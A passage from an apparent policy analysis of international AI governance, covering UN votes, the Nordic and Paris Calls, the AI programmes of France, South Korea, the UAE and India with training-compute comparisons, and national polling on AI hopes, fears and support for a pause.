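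In October, a Russian deputy foreign minister voiced concern about the United States renaming AI "super intelligence", according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The name matters because talks on "super intelligence" more naturally fall to the two countries close to building it than talks on AI, which every country uses.

A hotline doesn't limit AI development, so it cannot freeze any country's rank. The fear of lock-in would be more justified if the two governments later agreed on capability thresholds or chip controls and then presented the result to everyone else. At the Security Council, they still disagreed widely. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the American delegate opposed global governance of AI, while the Chinese delegate asked for restrictions and close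 cooperation.

### Critics who wanted more

Several campaigners thought the Call was too weak. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted every country to require licences for advanced AI, make executives criminally liable for serious harm and halt the most dangerous work, especially on AI that improves itself. He also wanted countries to shut out companies that did not meet basic safety requirements.

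A lagging state could adopt the last measure without waiting for the United States, because it controls its own market. But if Moldova did so, it would lose access to useful models, while OpenAI would lose little revenue. The European Union could make the threat credibly. Smaller countries would have to act together, and each would be tempted to keep its access while the others took the risk.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, doubted that governments should start with a new agreement. Negotiating one would take years, he said in a report by the Swiss financial site cash.ch, and the companies would carry on in the meantime. He wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and laws against computer attacks, with prison sentences or fines in the billions. His proposal mostly avoids the argument about rank, because it punishes harm instead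 of limiting capability. It also depends on the jurisdictions where the companies have staff and assets, so it gives Congo or Bangladesh no more influence than they have now.

MK wanted India to propose a temporary, verifiable limit with embedded evaluators and a fixed review date. He argued that India should combine it with wider access, public computing and local-language systems, because a pause would otherwise preserve the existing hierarchy. A review date would give lagging states some of the leverage that the NPT's members lost in 1995, when they extended the treaty indefinitely.

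Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, had modest expectations of the UN. She said "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, said the companies had called for governments to cooperate but had failed to engage meaningfully when the UN discussed AI.

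### What the votes add

Opposing a powerful state is slightly riskier in a recorded vote than in a speech, because that state can see who voted against it. The United States requested a recorded vote in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against.

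The vote was a clear defeat for the American position, although 72 of the 193 members did not vote, which is an easy way to avoid offending anyone. The panel only studies AI, so the vote shows support for shared information and a global forum, not for slower development.

Votes on military AI in December 2025 came closer to setting a limit. One resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. States without nuclear weapons could support the resolution without changing anything they did, which fits the pattern of the seabed vote.

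Argentina was one of the other three opponents. It also abstained on a milder text about military AI that passed by 167 to 5. These votes are consistent with Milei's speech, but also with his government's closeness to Washington.

#### November 2026

On 9 November France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) builds on the Nordic Call and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but only six states did: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but set no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did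 not sign.

The Paris Call included some of the companies that outsiders had wanted to restrain. But no African state signed it, and Bahrain was the only Asian state that did, so it did little to address the complaint that a few countries write the rules.

Pakistan returned to the subject at the Security Council that month. Its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He added that all states, and developing countries in particular, kept their right to use technology for peaceful purposes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Pakistan has never joined, recognizes almost the same right for nuclear energy.

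Shah was much readier to accept limits on military AI. A News reported that he asked for "measures of restraint and confidence-building" and for humans to keep control of decisions on nuclear weapons. This would bind Pakistan too, since it has such weapons. He also wanted a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems, which would protect a country worried about a better-equipped rival. Pakistan's support for restraint is more convincing on military AI than on frontier AI, where it has no leading developer to slow down.

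On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. The text warns against a few companies and states monopolising AI and calls for developing countries to have wider access to it. Brazil, India, China, Egypt, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

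Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that wanted a digital future not dictated by a few states and corporations, but 79 votes were only 44% of those cast, counting abstentions. He said Western governments had objected mainly to sharing technology, though the published reasons for their votes come mostly from Russian diplomats and media.

The resolution's official purpose was to support the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). At least 38 of the countries that had voted for the panel's members in February did not vote for this text. In 2024, 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution on AI cooperation and access, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*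 (2026). The demand for access evidently has more support than the vote on Russia's resolution suggests. Many governments probably disliked the sponsor, the wording on monopolies, or both.

The Russian text would not limit frontier models, and its sponsors excluded military AI, where Russia has said it sees no reason for further restrictions. Russia lags in AI and wants the leaders to share, but it is also a nuclear power, and it voted against the 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems, which would bind its own forces.

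The full Assembly was due to take up the resolution in December. Britain has said it will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards. The UN's second Global Dialogue is planned for New York in May of that year. Oweke expects that the first chance to give the panel and the dialogue stronger powers will come in 2027 or 2028.

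## National AI programmes in France, South Korea, the UAE and India

The test in the first section predicts that governments with their own AI programmes will resist a freeze most strongly. France, South Korea, the UAE and India all have one, but they responded differently to the Nordic Call for Control in September 2026. The UAE signed at the launch and press reports listed France as a supporter within days, while South Korea and India were not on the launch list. Having a programme therefore doesn't by itself make a government refuse every kind of oversight, though it may still make a government oppose rules that would restrict the programme.

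### How far the four are from the frontier

The computation used to train a model is a convenient shared measure, because lawmakers write thresholds in the same unit. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. K-EXAONE, from the South Korean company LG, uses 23 billion parameters per token and was trained on about 11 trillion tokens, which gives 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

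The table applies this to a large, well-documented model from each country, all released between December 2025 and early 2026.

| Country | Model | Training operations | Increase needed to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 3 | about 9 × 10²⁴ | 11 times |
| UAE | K2-V2 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 20 times |
| South Korea | K-EXAONE | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 66 times |
| India | Sarvam 105B | 7 × 10²³ | 135 times |

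The French figure is the least certain because Mistral has said that it used 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips but not how much text it trained on. The estimate assumes three months of training at 40% of the chips' top speed, and would double if training took six months.

Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and that training Grok 4, released by the American company xAI in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. By these estimates, all four models used less computation than GPT-4. Grok 4 used about 55 times as much as the French model and almost 700 times as much as the Indian one. Leading developers have released newer models since.

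The gap in quality is smaller than these ratios suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier in late 2024 with a model trained on about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because its training was very efficient. Training computation is therefore a better guide to whether a rule based on the number of operations would cover a programme than to how good the programme's models are.

The four governments also differ in what they have bought and from whom.

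| Country | Computing capacity | Public money | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral announced a data centre with 18,000 Nvidia chips in 2025 | About €2.5 billion for AI in the state investment plan France 2030 | Nvidia chips, foreign investors |
| South Korea | Nvidia promised 260,000 chips in 2025, about a fifth of them for the government | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) proposed for AI in the 2026 budget | Nvidia chips, American military protection |
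| UAE | A planned one-gigawatt site for OpenAI, with 200 megawatts due first | No comparable total; state-backed companies and funds do much of the spending | American export licences and partners |
| India | About 38,000 subsidised chips | 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years | Foreign chips and models |

The amounts cover different periods and purposes, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes. The chip figures include both promised chips and chips already in operation. All four programmes still rely mainly on Nvidia chips, so the US government could slow any of them by restricting exports.

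### France: from the AI Act to the Paris Call

France has the clearest record of defending a national developer against regulation. In 2023, when the French developer Mistral was a few months old, the European Union was deciding whether its AI Act should cover general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. The European Parliament wanted to impose binding duties on the developers of these models. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed instead that developers write codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and owned shares in it, campaigned publicly for lighter rules.

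The compromise that December gave France part of what it wanted. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and summarise their training data, but open models are exempt from some duties. Developers must also test for serious risks and report incidents if their model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A few days later, President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France nevertheless joined the other members in approving the law in February 2024.

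France objected to the cost of complying with the AI Act, which falls harder on a young company than on Google. This objection is close to Marwala's worry that safety rules can act as trade barriers. France was not resisting a freeze in the strict sense, because the Act did not cap anyone's models. Its case was weakened later in February, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it. The deal annoyed members of the European Parliament who had been told that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence.

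Mistral has wanted less regulation while also wanting to be seen as compliant. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the EU's AI Act. That same month, the company agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

#### Why Macron turned to international rules

Macron has kept promoting French AI. In February 2025 he announced €109 billion of private investment in France, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. The UAE had promised €30–50 billion of it, so France's bid for independence depends partly on Emirati money. That November he told public authorities and industry to "stop being naïve" and support European systems, Science|Business reported.

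In June 2026, an American order took Anthropic's latest models offline. This increased European distrust of American dominance in AI, according to Newsday (2026), and Anthropic said the security concern did not justify the order. At the G7 summit a few days later, Macron urged wealthy democracies to work together on regulating advanced AI, WGAU (2026) reported. He had a safety reason to want this, and he probably also wanted some say over systems that Washington could switch off.

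France's absence from the Call's launch list in September is therefore hard to read as opposition. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted that the French AI minister had not commented on it. The article also cautioned that not signing is different from rejecting the principle. Two days after the launch, the Security Council held a session on AI that France had convened, according to El Cronista's *UN*. France may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

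#### What the Paris Call requires

That initiative came on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the commitments in the Paris Call:

- **Developers** will publish what their advanced models can do, their limits and their known risks. They will let qualified independent experts test the models, set up ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight.
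- **Governments** will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.
- **Both, with researchers,** will build a common framework for evaluation. It will cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons risks, and loss of control. Results that are not sensitive will go into a public repository in a standard format.

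The signatories also promised better early warnings of serious incidents and will study a new mechanism for international cooperation.

The ten companies that signed also included Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Of the eight other countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone did not sign. Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), but she did not give this as a reason for not signing.

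Libnanews also noted that the French announcement specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. The lack of shared risk limits that Stanciuc reported is probably a bigger weakness. If OpenAI and Mistral each found that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, both should disclose the risk and let outsiders test the model, but there is no agreed limit for deciding whether either company may release it. Better reporting would still help governments, but it would give them little power to act on a bad result.

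The Paris Call resembles what France wanted in 2023, which was commitments by developers with no penalties. Macron has become much more willing to talk about loss of control, but his government has not shown that it would accept a binding limit on Mistral. The Call also has a commercial advantage for France, because Mistral already has to follow European law and the Call asks its American competitors to make some similar promises in every market.

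France included its own developer in the Paris Call, as Canada did with Cohere, which makes both countries' support somewhat more convincing. The Élysée text presents its rules as a foundation for "safe adoption", so France could sign it without choosing between safety and a larger AI industry.

### South Korea: a threshold above its own models

South Korea's government says it wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers. In August 2025 it chose five teams to build national models, gave them chips and data, and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. It wanted their models to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones.

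In January 2026 South Korea's government dropped the teams from Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had built part of its model on a trained component from China's Alibaba, which broke the rule that entries must be independently developed. LG's team scored highest in that round. The government's decision to disqualify a strong company for using a foreign component shows that it values independence as well as performance. In the earlier test, V (the value of catching up) is therefore high for South Korea even if its models never lead.

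South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in the same month. If a model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and meets some further conditions, its developer must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and monitor safety incidents. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is ten times Europe's. LG's K-EXAONE would need 66 times as much training computation to reach it, so for now the duty it triggers can apply only to leading foreign developers. South Korea has therefore accepted a threshold in law without restricting the programme it pays for. This fits the idea that governments object mainly to limits on their own developers, but it doesn't prove that the ministry chose the number to protect LG. President Biden's administration and California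 had already used 10²⁶, and South Korea may have wanted to match American practice.

South Korea has also hosted efforts at restraint. At its AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to define what levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The signatories included Naver, Samsung, Mistral and two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. On paper this goes further than the Paris Call, because it could require a company to stop developing or deploying a model. But each company sets its own risk levels, so no outsider decides when it must stop.

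President Lee Jae Myung spoke mostly about access to AI at the United Nations in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix report that he proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would improve healthcare, social security, work, housing and culture. He also proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country or person would miss out on AI's basic benefits. Both proposals concern the benefits that lagging states receive, and neither would slow frontier development or limit the states behind it. They would also let South Korea present itself as a provider of AI to poorer countries.

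South Korea has another reason to be wary of a cap on chips. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the fast memory that goes into AI processors, so a worldwide limit on large data centres would reduce their sales. Even a rule that placed no limits on Korean models could cost the country money. South Korea is an awkward example of a lagging state because it earns money when the leaders build more data centres.

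### The UAE: hosting American AI

The UAE's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, when it was among the largest models that anyone could download. Training it on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. K2-V2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released in December 2025, used only about a third more computation. Over roughly the same period, the computation used to train leading models grew about 25-fold, based on estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4.

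The UAE's investment in data centres grew greatly. G42 is building a site for OpenAI, which OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate, as part of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Chatham House describes the arrangement as a trade in which the UAE gave up the goal of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American systems and investment in infrastructure. The UAE can get these terms because it offers money and energy that American companies want.

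The UAE had little to lose by signing the Call for Control, because most of the companies that outside evaluators would test are American. A test before release might delay a model that runs in Abu Dhabi, but it would not close the data centre. Signing could also help the government argue that it can be trusted with advanced chips, and give it a part in any talks on a new institution.

These reasons are inferences, since the Call lists its signatories without explaining why each one joined. The foreign minister signed, and he may have been thinking more about the UAE's relations with the Nordic and European governments behind the Call than about chips. The UAE also belongs to BRICS and regularly cooperates with governments that disagree with each other.

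A cap on the number of chips would affect the UAE much more than a testing requirement would, because large data centres are now its main AI asset. If its government objects to a limit, it will probably object to a cap like this. A ban on training models with more than 10²⁶ operations might hardly matter to the UAE, as long as customers still paid to run existing models in Abu Dhabi.

### India: no reason to pause

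India's IT ministry has answered calls for a pause most directly, saying the country had no reason to pause AI research because it was not at the frontier, according to Kumari's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going*. Much of India's AI work is on applications and models for domestic needs.

The ministry said that the reason for a pause by OpenAI did not apply to Indian developers, which is different from objecting that a pause would lock India into second place. If only the leaders stopped, Indian companies could continue and the gap would narrow. Kumari suggests that slower progress at the frontier would give India time to expand its computing capacity, build models for local needs and improve its defences. India's nuclear diplomats had objected to a treaty that restrained only the states that were behind, and a pause by the leaders would do the reverse.

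A general halt to AI development would affect India's own work on models. The government's IndiaAI Mission has selected 20 proposals for Indian models, 12 for large language models and 8 for small ones. By July 2026 it had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour).

The 200,000 chips in xAI's Memphis data centre could supply the allocation's 9.3 million chip-hours in two days. If all those hours were on H100 chips running at 40% of top speed, they would provide about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A single model trained with all of that computing would barely pass Europe's threshold and reach an eighth of South Korea's.

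Sarvam, the Bengaluru company that built the Indian model in the table, plans a model with a trillion parameters. If it used 32 billion parameters per token, as one Chinese model of that size does, and were trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. India could therefore keep developing models for years under a common ceiling set at today's frontier, but a halt on all large new models could stop Sarvam's next project before it was finished.

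S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, seemed to want to prevent such a halt when he defended each nation's right to its own models at the UN General Assembly. Jahangir and Hendrix quote him as wanting each state to deploy them according to "its national goals and priorities". This right would be compatible with tests, or with a ceiling that India had not reached, but hard to reconcile with an international body that could forbid India to train a model as good as an existing American one.

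The government still accepts some safety rules. Indian law already requires reports of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and officials are tightening the rules on when those reports are due and what they must contain. Kumari quotes Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of Sarvam, who called AI a "weapon system" and wanted India to develop it faster to defend itself. Kumari also quotes Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, who considered a worldwide pause unlikely and thought India should keep its options open, but preferred basic research to matching American spending on frontier models.

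Kumar's argument suggests that a higher risk from the leaders' systems can give a lagging state a reason to build its own rather than favour restraint, if its government expects the leaders to continue whatever it says. India also has experience of dependence, since some AI companies have restricted access to their models there. The founder of an Indian investment firm said this could push start-ups towards open models.

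Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) considered wider adoption a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown at the frontier. They may well be right about most of the economy, since farmers, hospitals and small firms can use AI for years without an Indian frontier model. But a government worried about security has stronger reasons to want one.

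### Do programmes make governments oppose limits?

The table shows what the four governments have said or accepted. A dash means the statements and laws described above do not cover the point.

| State | Pauses | Thresholds | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | – | Voted for the EU's 10²⁵ threshold after opposing binding rules for models | Joined the Call for Control late; launched the Paris Call |
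| South Korea | – | Set 10²⁶ in its own rules | Requires risk management above the threshold; was not on the Call's launch list |
| UAE | – | Signed a text that would convene states when models cross thresholds | Signed the Call at launch |
| India | Sees no reason to pause its own research | – | Tightening incident reports; was not on the Call's launch list |

None of the four countries has opposed every limit. France resisted a binding rule that would have imposed costs on Mistral, then supported voluntary commitments that Mistral was willing to sign. South Korea set its threshold far above the level of its own models. The UAE accepted tests aimed mainly at its American partners. India rejected a pause in its own research but did not object to one elsewhere. The best explanation is that governments with AI programmes are careful about limits that would bind those programmes.

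The evidence is strongest for France in 2023, because its government worked against a specific rule while that rule could still change. It is weaker for the other three countries. South Korea's threshold may simply follow American precedent, India's statement came through a newspaper when nobody had formally asked India to pause, and the UAE gave no reason.

Even in the French case, general dislike of regulation may have mattered as well as national programmes. Germany also had a developer to protect in 2023, Aleph Alpha, but it signed the Call for Control at launch in 2026. Italy joined the 2023 proposal without a developer of Mistral's standing.

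These four states and Canada are the five lagging states counted in the first section as having a programme or backing a developer. Two of the five, Canada and the UAE, signed the Call at its launch. Among the other 186 members of the United Nations, excluding the United States and China, 18 signed, or about 10%. This does not support the idea that having a programme makes governments oppose outside testing, though the comparison is rough because richer states were more likely to sign.

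#### Dependence on Washington

A rival explanation is that these governments choose their positions with the United States in mind, since it supplies their chips and opposes global regulation. South Korea also relies on American troops, so it may have seen little benefit in signing a text that annoyed President Trump.

But the UAE signed the Call, and it is at least as exposed, because its largest projects need American licences and partners. India didn't sign, yet in November it voted for a Russian resolution on AI that most Western governments opposed, so deference to Washington alone is unlikely to explain its absence.

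An earlier case also counts against the explanation. In February 2025 the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement of the AI summit that France hosted in Paris. India and South Korea signed, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), and the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* also lists the UAE as a signatory. The statement contained no limit on frontier models, so signing it required little, but all four countries signed despite the American refusal.

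Dependence on the United States can also make a government want more oversight. After Washington forced Anthropic's models offline, Macron had a stronger reason to want international rules, since a common standard might make access less subject to one president's decisions. But if dependence can explain both French support and South Korean silence, it predicts little unless we know in advance which effect will be stronger. It may better predict how governments respond to rules that Washington actively fights. For example, a vote on an international chip registry would put far more pressure on Abu Dhabi than the Nordic text did.

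#### What four cases can prove

Four cases cannot settle the question. All four governments have a programme, so comparing them cannot show what they would have done without one. They also differ in wealth, alliances, domestic politics and relations with the governments that wrote the Call. With so few cases, a late signature by South Korea would be enough to make three of the four supporters of the Call.

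The outcomes are also weak. Apart from the European and South Korean laws, most of the texts in this comparison are voluntary, and none would have stopped a training run that any of the four countries had planned. A government would reveal more about its position when a rule began to restrict a model it had paid for. South Korea may become such a case if LG or a domestic rival approaches the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The government set that threshold by decree, so it could raise it without a new vote in parliament.

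## Public hope and fear about AI in different countries

Ministers in France, South Korea and India protect their national AI programmes, but voters may care less about rank. In September 2026, 53% of Canadians and Britons said they would accept their country falling behind in AI if this guaranteed safety, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026). Most surveys measure general feelings about AI rather than views on this trade-off, and their results depend heavily on the wording.

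### Who was asked, and what

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly online survey, the AI Monitor, in about 30 countries. It asks whether people agree with each of a series of statements, so one person can report both excitement and nervousness about AI. In 2025, an average of 52% agreed that AI products are exciting and 53% that they cause nervousness, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*. The two shares were again almost equal in 2026.

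For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median results were 34% mainly concerned, 16% mainly excited and 42% equally both, as the South African trade site IT-Online reported. According to Pew, the results outside the United States come from nationally representative surveys of 28,333 people.

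Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for their 2025 study, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), uses Ipsos data for its main international charts. The report is often cited as a further source, but those charts do not independently confirm Ipsos's findings.

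### Is Asia still more hopeful?

In Ipsos's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 40% in Canada and 39% in the United States. The figure had risen by about 10 points since 2022 in Germany and France, both sceptical countries. But Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) still found people in Asia and Latin America more positive on average than those in Europe and North America.

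Southeast Asia stands out in these surveys. Stanford HAI reports that more than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years. This is limited evidence of optimism, because someone who expects to lose a job to AI could give the same answer.

Pew's results support only part of the pattern. According to Gondola's summary, 10% of Americans and 9% of Canadians were mainly excited, among the lowest shares. But Israel had the highest share, at 29%, and Sweden and South Korea (22% each) were slightly ahead of Nigeria (20%). About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, which put Brazil among the five most worried countries, although Ipsos describes Latin America as fairly positive. Pew found no country where "mainly excited" was the most common answer.

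Attitudes toward AI differ more clearly between English-speaking countries and much of Asia than between rich and poor countries. South Korea and Singapore are rich and fairly relaxed about AI, while Brazil is much poorer and worried about it.

### Why countries differ

#### Growth and jobs

Ipsos found that excitement about AI seemed tied to people's economic outlook. People who expect AI to bring growth have a reason to welcome it, and in the earlier test they would assign a high value to G, the growth lost under a limit. Liking AI could also be the cause, since people who already like it may expect more from it.

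Fear for jobs may explain some of the pessimism in richer countries. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income ones. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll of 2,051 Americans, found that those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects.

South Korea and Singapore are again awkward cases, because both have many office workers whose jobs AI could affect. Exposure may worry people less where they expect new jobs to replace the old ones. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes an 11-country survey in which demand for strict rules on workplace AI fell sharply if new jobs appeared alongside the losses.

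#### Experience of use

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American group that favours new technology, thinks people have come to fear AI before they have had much experience with it. He notes that a third of respondents in the September poll had never or very rarely used AI software, Magyar Nemzet reported.

If so, worry should fall as use spreads, but among Americans it has risen. In a survey funded by Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of 21 countries had used an AI application in the past year, and that use was still rising. The share of Americans who were mainly concerned about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, according to the survey firm SSRS (2026), which cites Pew. Most of that rise had happened by 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, and greater use since then has not reversed it.

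#### Trust in government

Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 22% of Greeks, who were among the most worried about AI. People may fear a powerful technology less if they expect their government to control it. In the United States, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But trust in government is hard to separate from general optimism, and people in authoritarian countries may not tell pollsters what they think.

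#### Who answers online surveys

Ipsos cautions that its samples in countries such as India, Indonesia and Brazil are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Suppose an online survey can reach 40% of a country's adults, and 80% of those adults welcome AI, compared with 45% of everyone else. The survey would show 80% of adults welcoming AI, when the true national figure would be 59%.

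This could explain much of the difference between Ipsos and Pew on Brazil, where Pew interviews people face to face. The wording may also matter. People in some cultures are more likely to agree with any statement, which raises scores in an Ipsos survey but has less effect when Pew asks them to choose between answers.

Sampling cannot explain the calm about AI in South Korea or Singapore, where nearly everyone is online. It also doesn't explain the whole gap between countries, since Nigerians in Pew's survey were still about twice as likely as Canadians to be mainly excited about AI. Jobs and trust in government probably explain some of the remaining gap, but neither accounts for attitudes in every country.

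### Excitement, fear of catastrophe and support for rules

Ipsos's 2025 averages for excitement and nervousness about AI add up to 105%, so at least 5% of respondents must have said they felt both. The overlap is probably much larger, because 42% in Pew's typical country chose "equally both". Ranking countries from most hopeful to most fearful doesn't show how many people feel both.

In American polls from the autumn of 2026, the public expressed both hope and fear about AI and wanted it regulated. CBS News found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but most also expected AI to help bring medical and scientific breakthroughs. They leaned towards government restrictions, but few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. In a survey reported by the Los Angeles Times, 64% said AI was developing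 too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very important for the government to keep it under human control. About half said promoting innovation was very important.

These answers are less contradictory than they look. Someone can use a chatbot at work, fear a future system and want a regulator, just as a driver can support speed limits. But the demands do conflict if slower development would let China take the lead, and respondents don't have to choose between them when a poll covers each in a separate question.

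Support for regulation is also much broader than fear. In the survey that Social Europe described, majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, including about 60% of people in South Korea and more than 80% in Britain. Yet only 16% of South Koreans told Pew that they were mainly concerned about AI. Pollsters conducted the 11-country survey in spring 2024, so the demand for oversight predates the AI break-ins of 2026.

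### What six Western publics said about a pause

The research firm Public First asked the most direct question about limits in a poll commissioned by the news outlet Politico. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, it surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Respondents could say that AI was already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because of the benefits.

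Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. Between 31% and 40% wanted to continue, and a sizeable group chose neither. The British figure was 50.8%, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, as the Ukrainian-language Irtafax reported, and the other five countries were lower, so Digi24's description of the result as a majority for a pause is too strong.

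In each country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. On average, 12% thought this was almost certain, and about a quarter chose "moderate", the mildest answer included in the total. In Britain, nearly two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, so more than one in ten Britons must have seen such a risk but not chosen a pause. They may have doubted that a pause would work, or thought the benefits of AI were worth the danger.

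The question did not specify whether a pause would apply to China, whether countries behind the frontier could catch up, or who would check compliance. Support might rise if every country had to stop and fall if rivals could carry on.

Gillespie and colleagues came closest to asking about a treaty. About three-quarters of their respondents wanted international laws on AI, but such laws could require anything from labels on AI-made images to a ban on training larger models.

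#### Falling behind for safety

Voters' willingness to fall behind matters to the objection that limits would lock in countries' current ranks. If the 53% of Canadians and Britons who said they would accept falling behind meant it, they value catching up (V) less than their governments' spending on AI suggests.

Voters in the leading country can feel differently. Almost half of Trump's 2024 voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks, Irtafax reported. Still, 44% of them supported a pause and 40% opposed one. The comparison between one party's voters and whole nations is rough, but it suggests that people may mind losing a lead more than never having one.

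The question about falling behind also makes the trade look easy, because respondents were offered safety in return. A real government might give up its programme and still face danger from someone else's models. The question also didn't describe the gap as permanent, and a voter who would accept being two years behind might reject a treaty that kept the country there permanently.

### Do governments follow public opinion?

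If public fear shaped policy, governments with worried voters should have been the most likely to sign the Nordic Call for Control in September 2026. The table compares public opinion in each country with whether its government signed. "Concerned" and "excited" are the shares of people Pew found to be mainly one or the other.

| Country | Public opinion | Signed the Call at launch? |
|---|---|---|
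| United States | 50% concerned | No |
| Italy | 50% concerned | No |
| Australia | About half concerned | Yes |
| Brazil | About half concerned | No |
| Greece | About half concerned | No |
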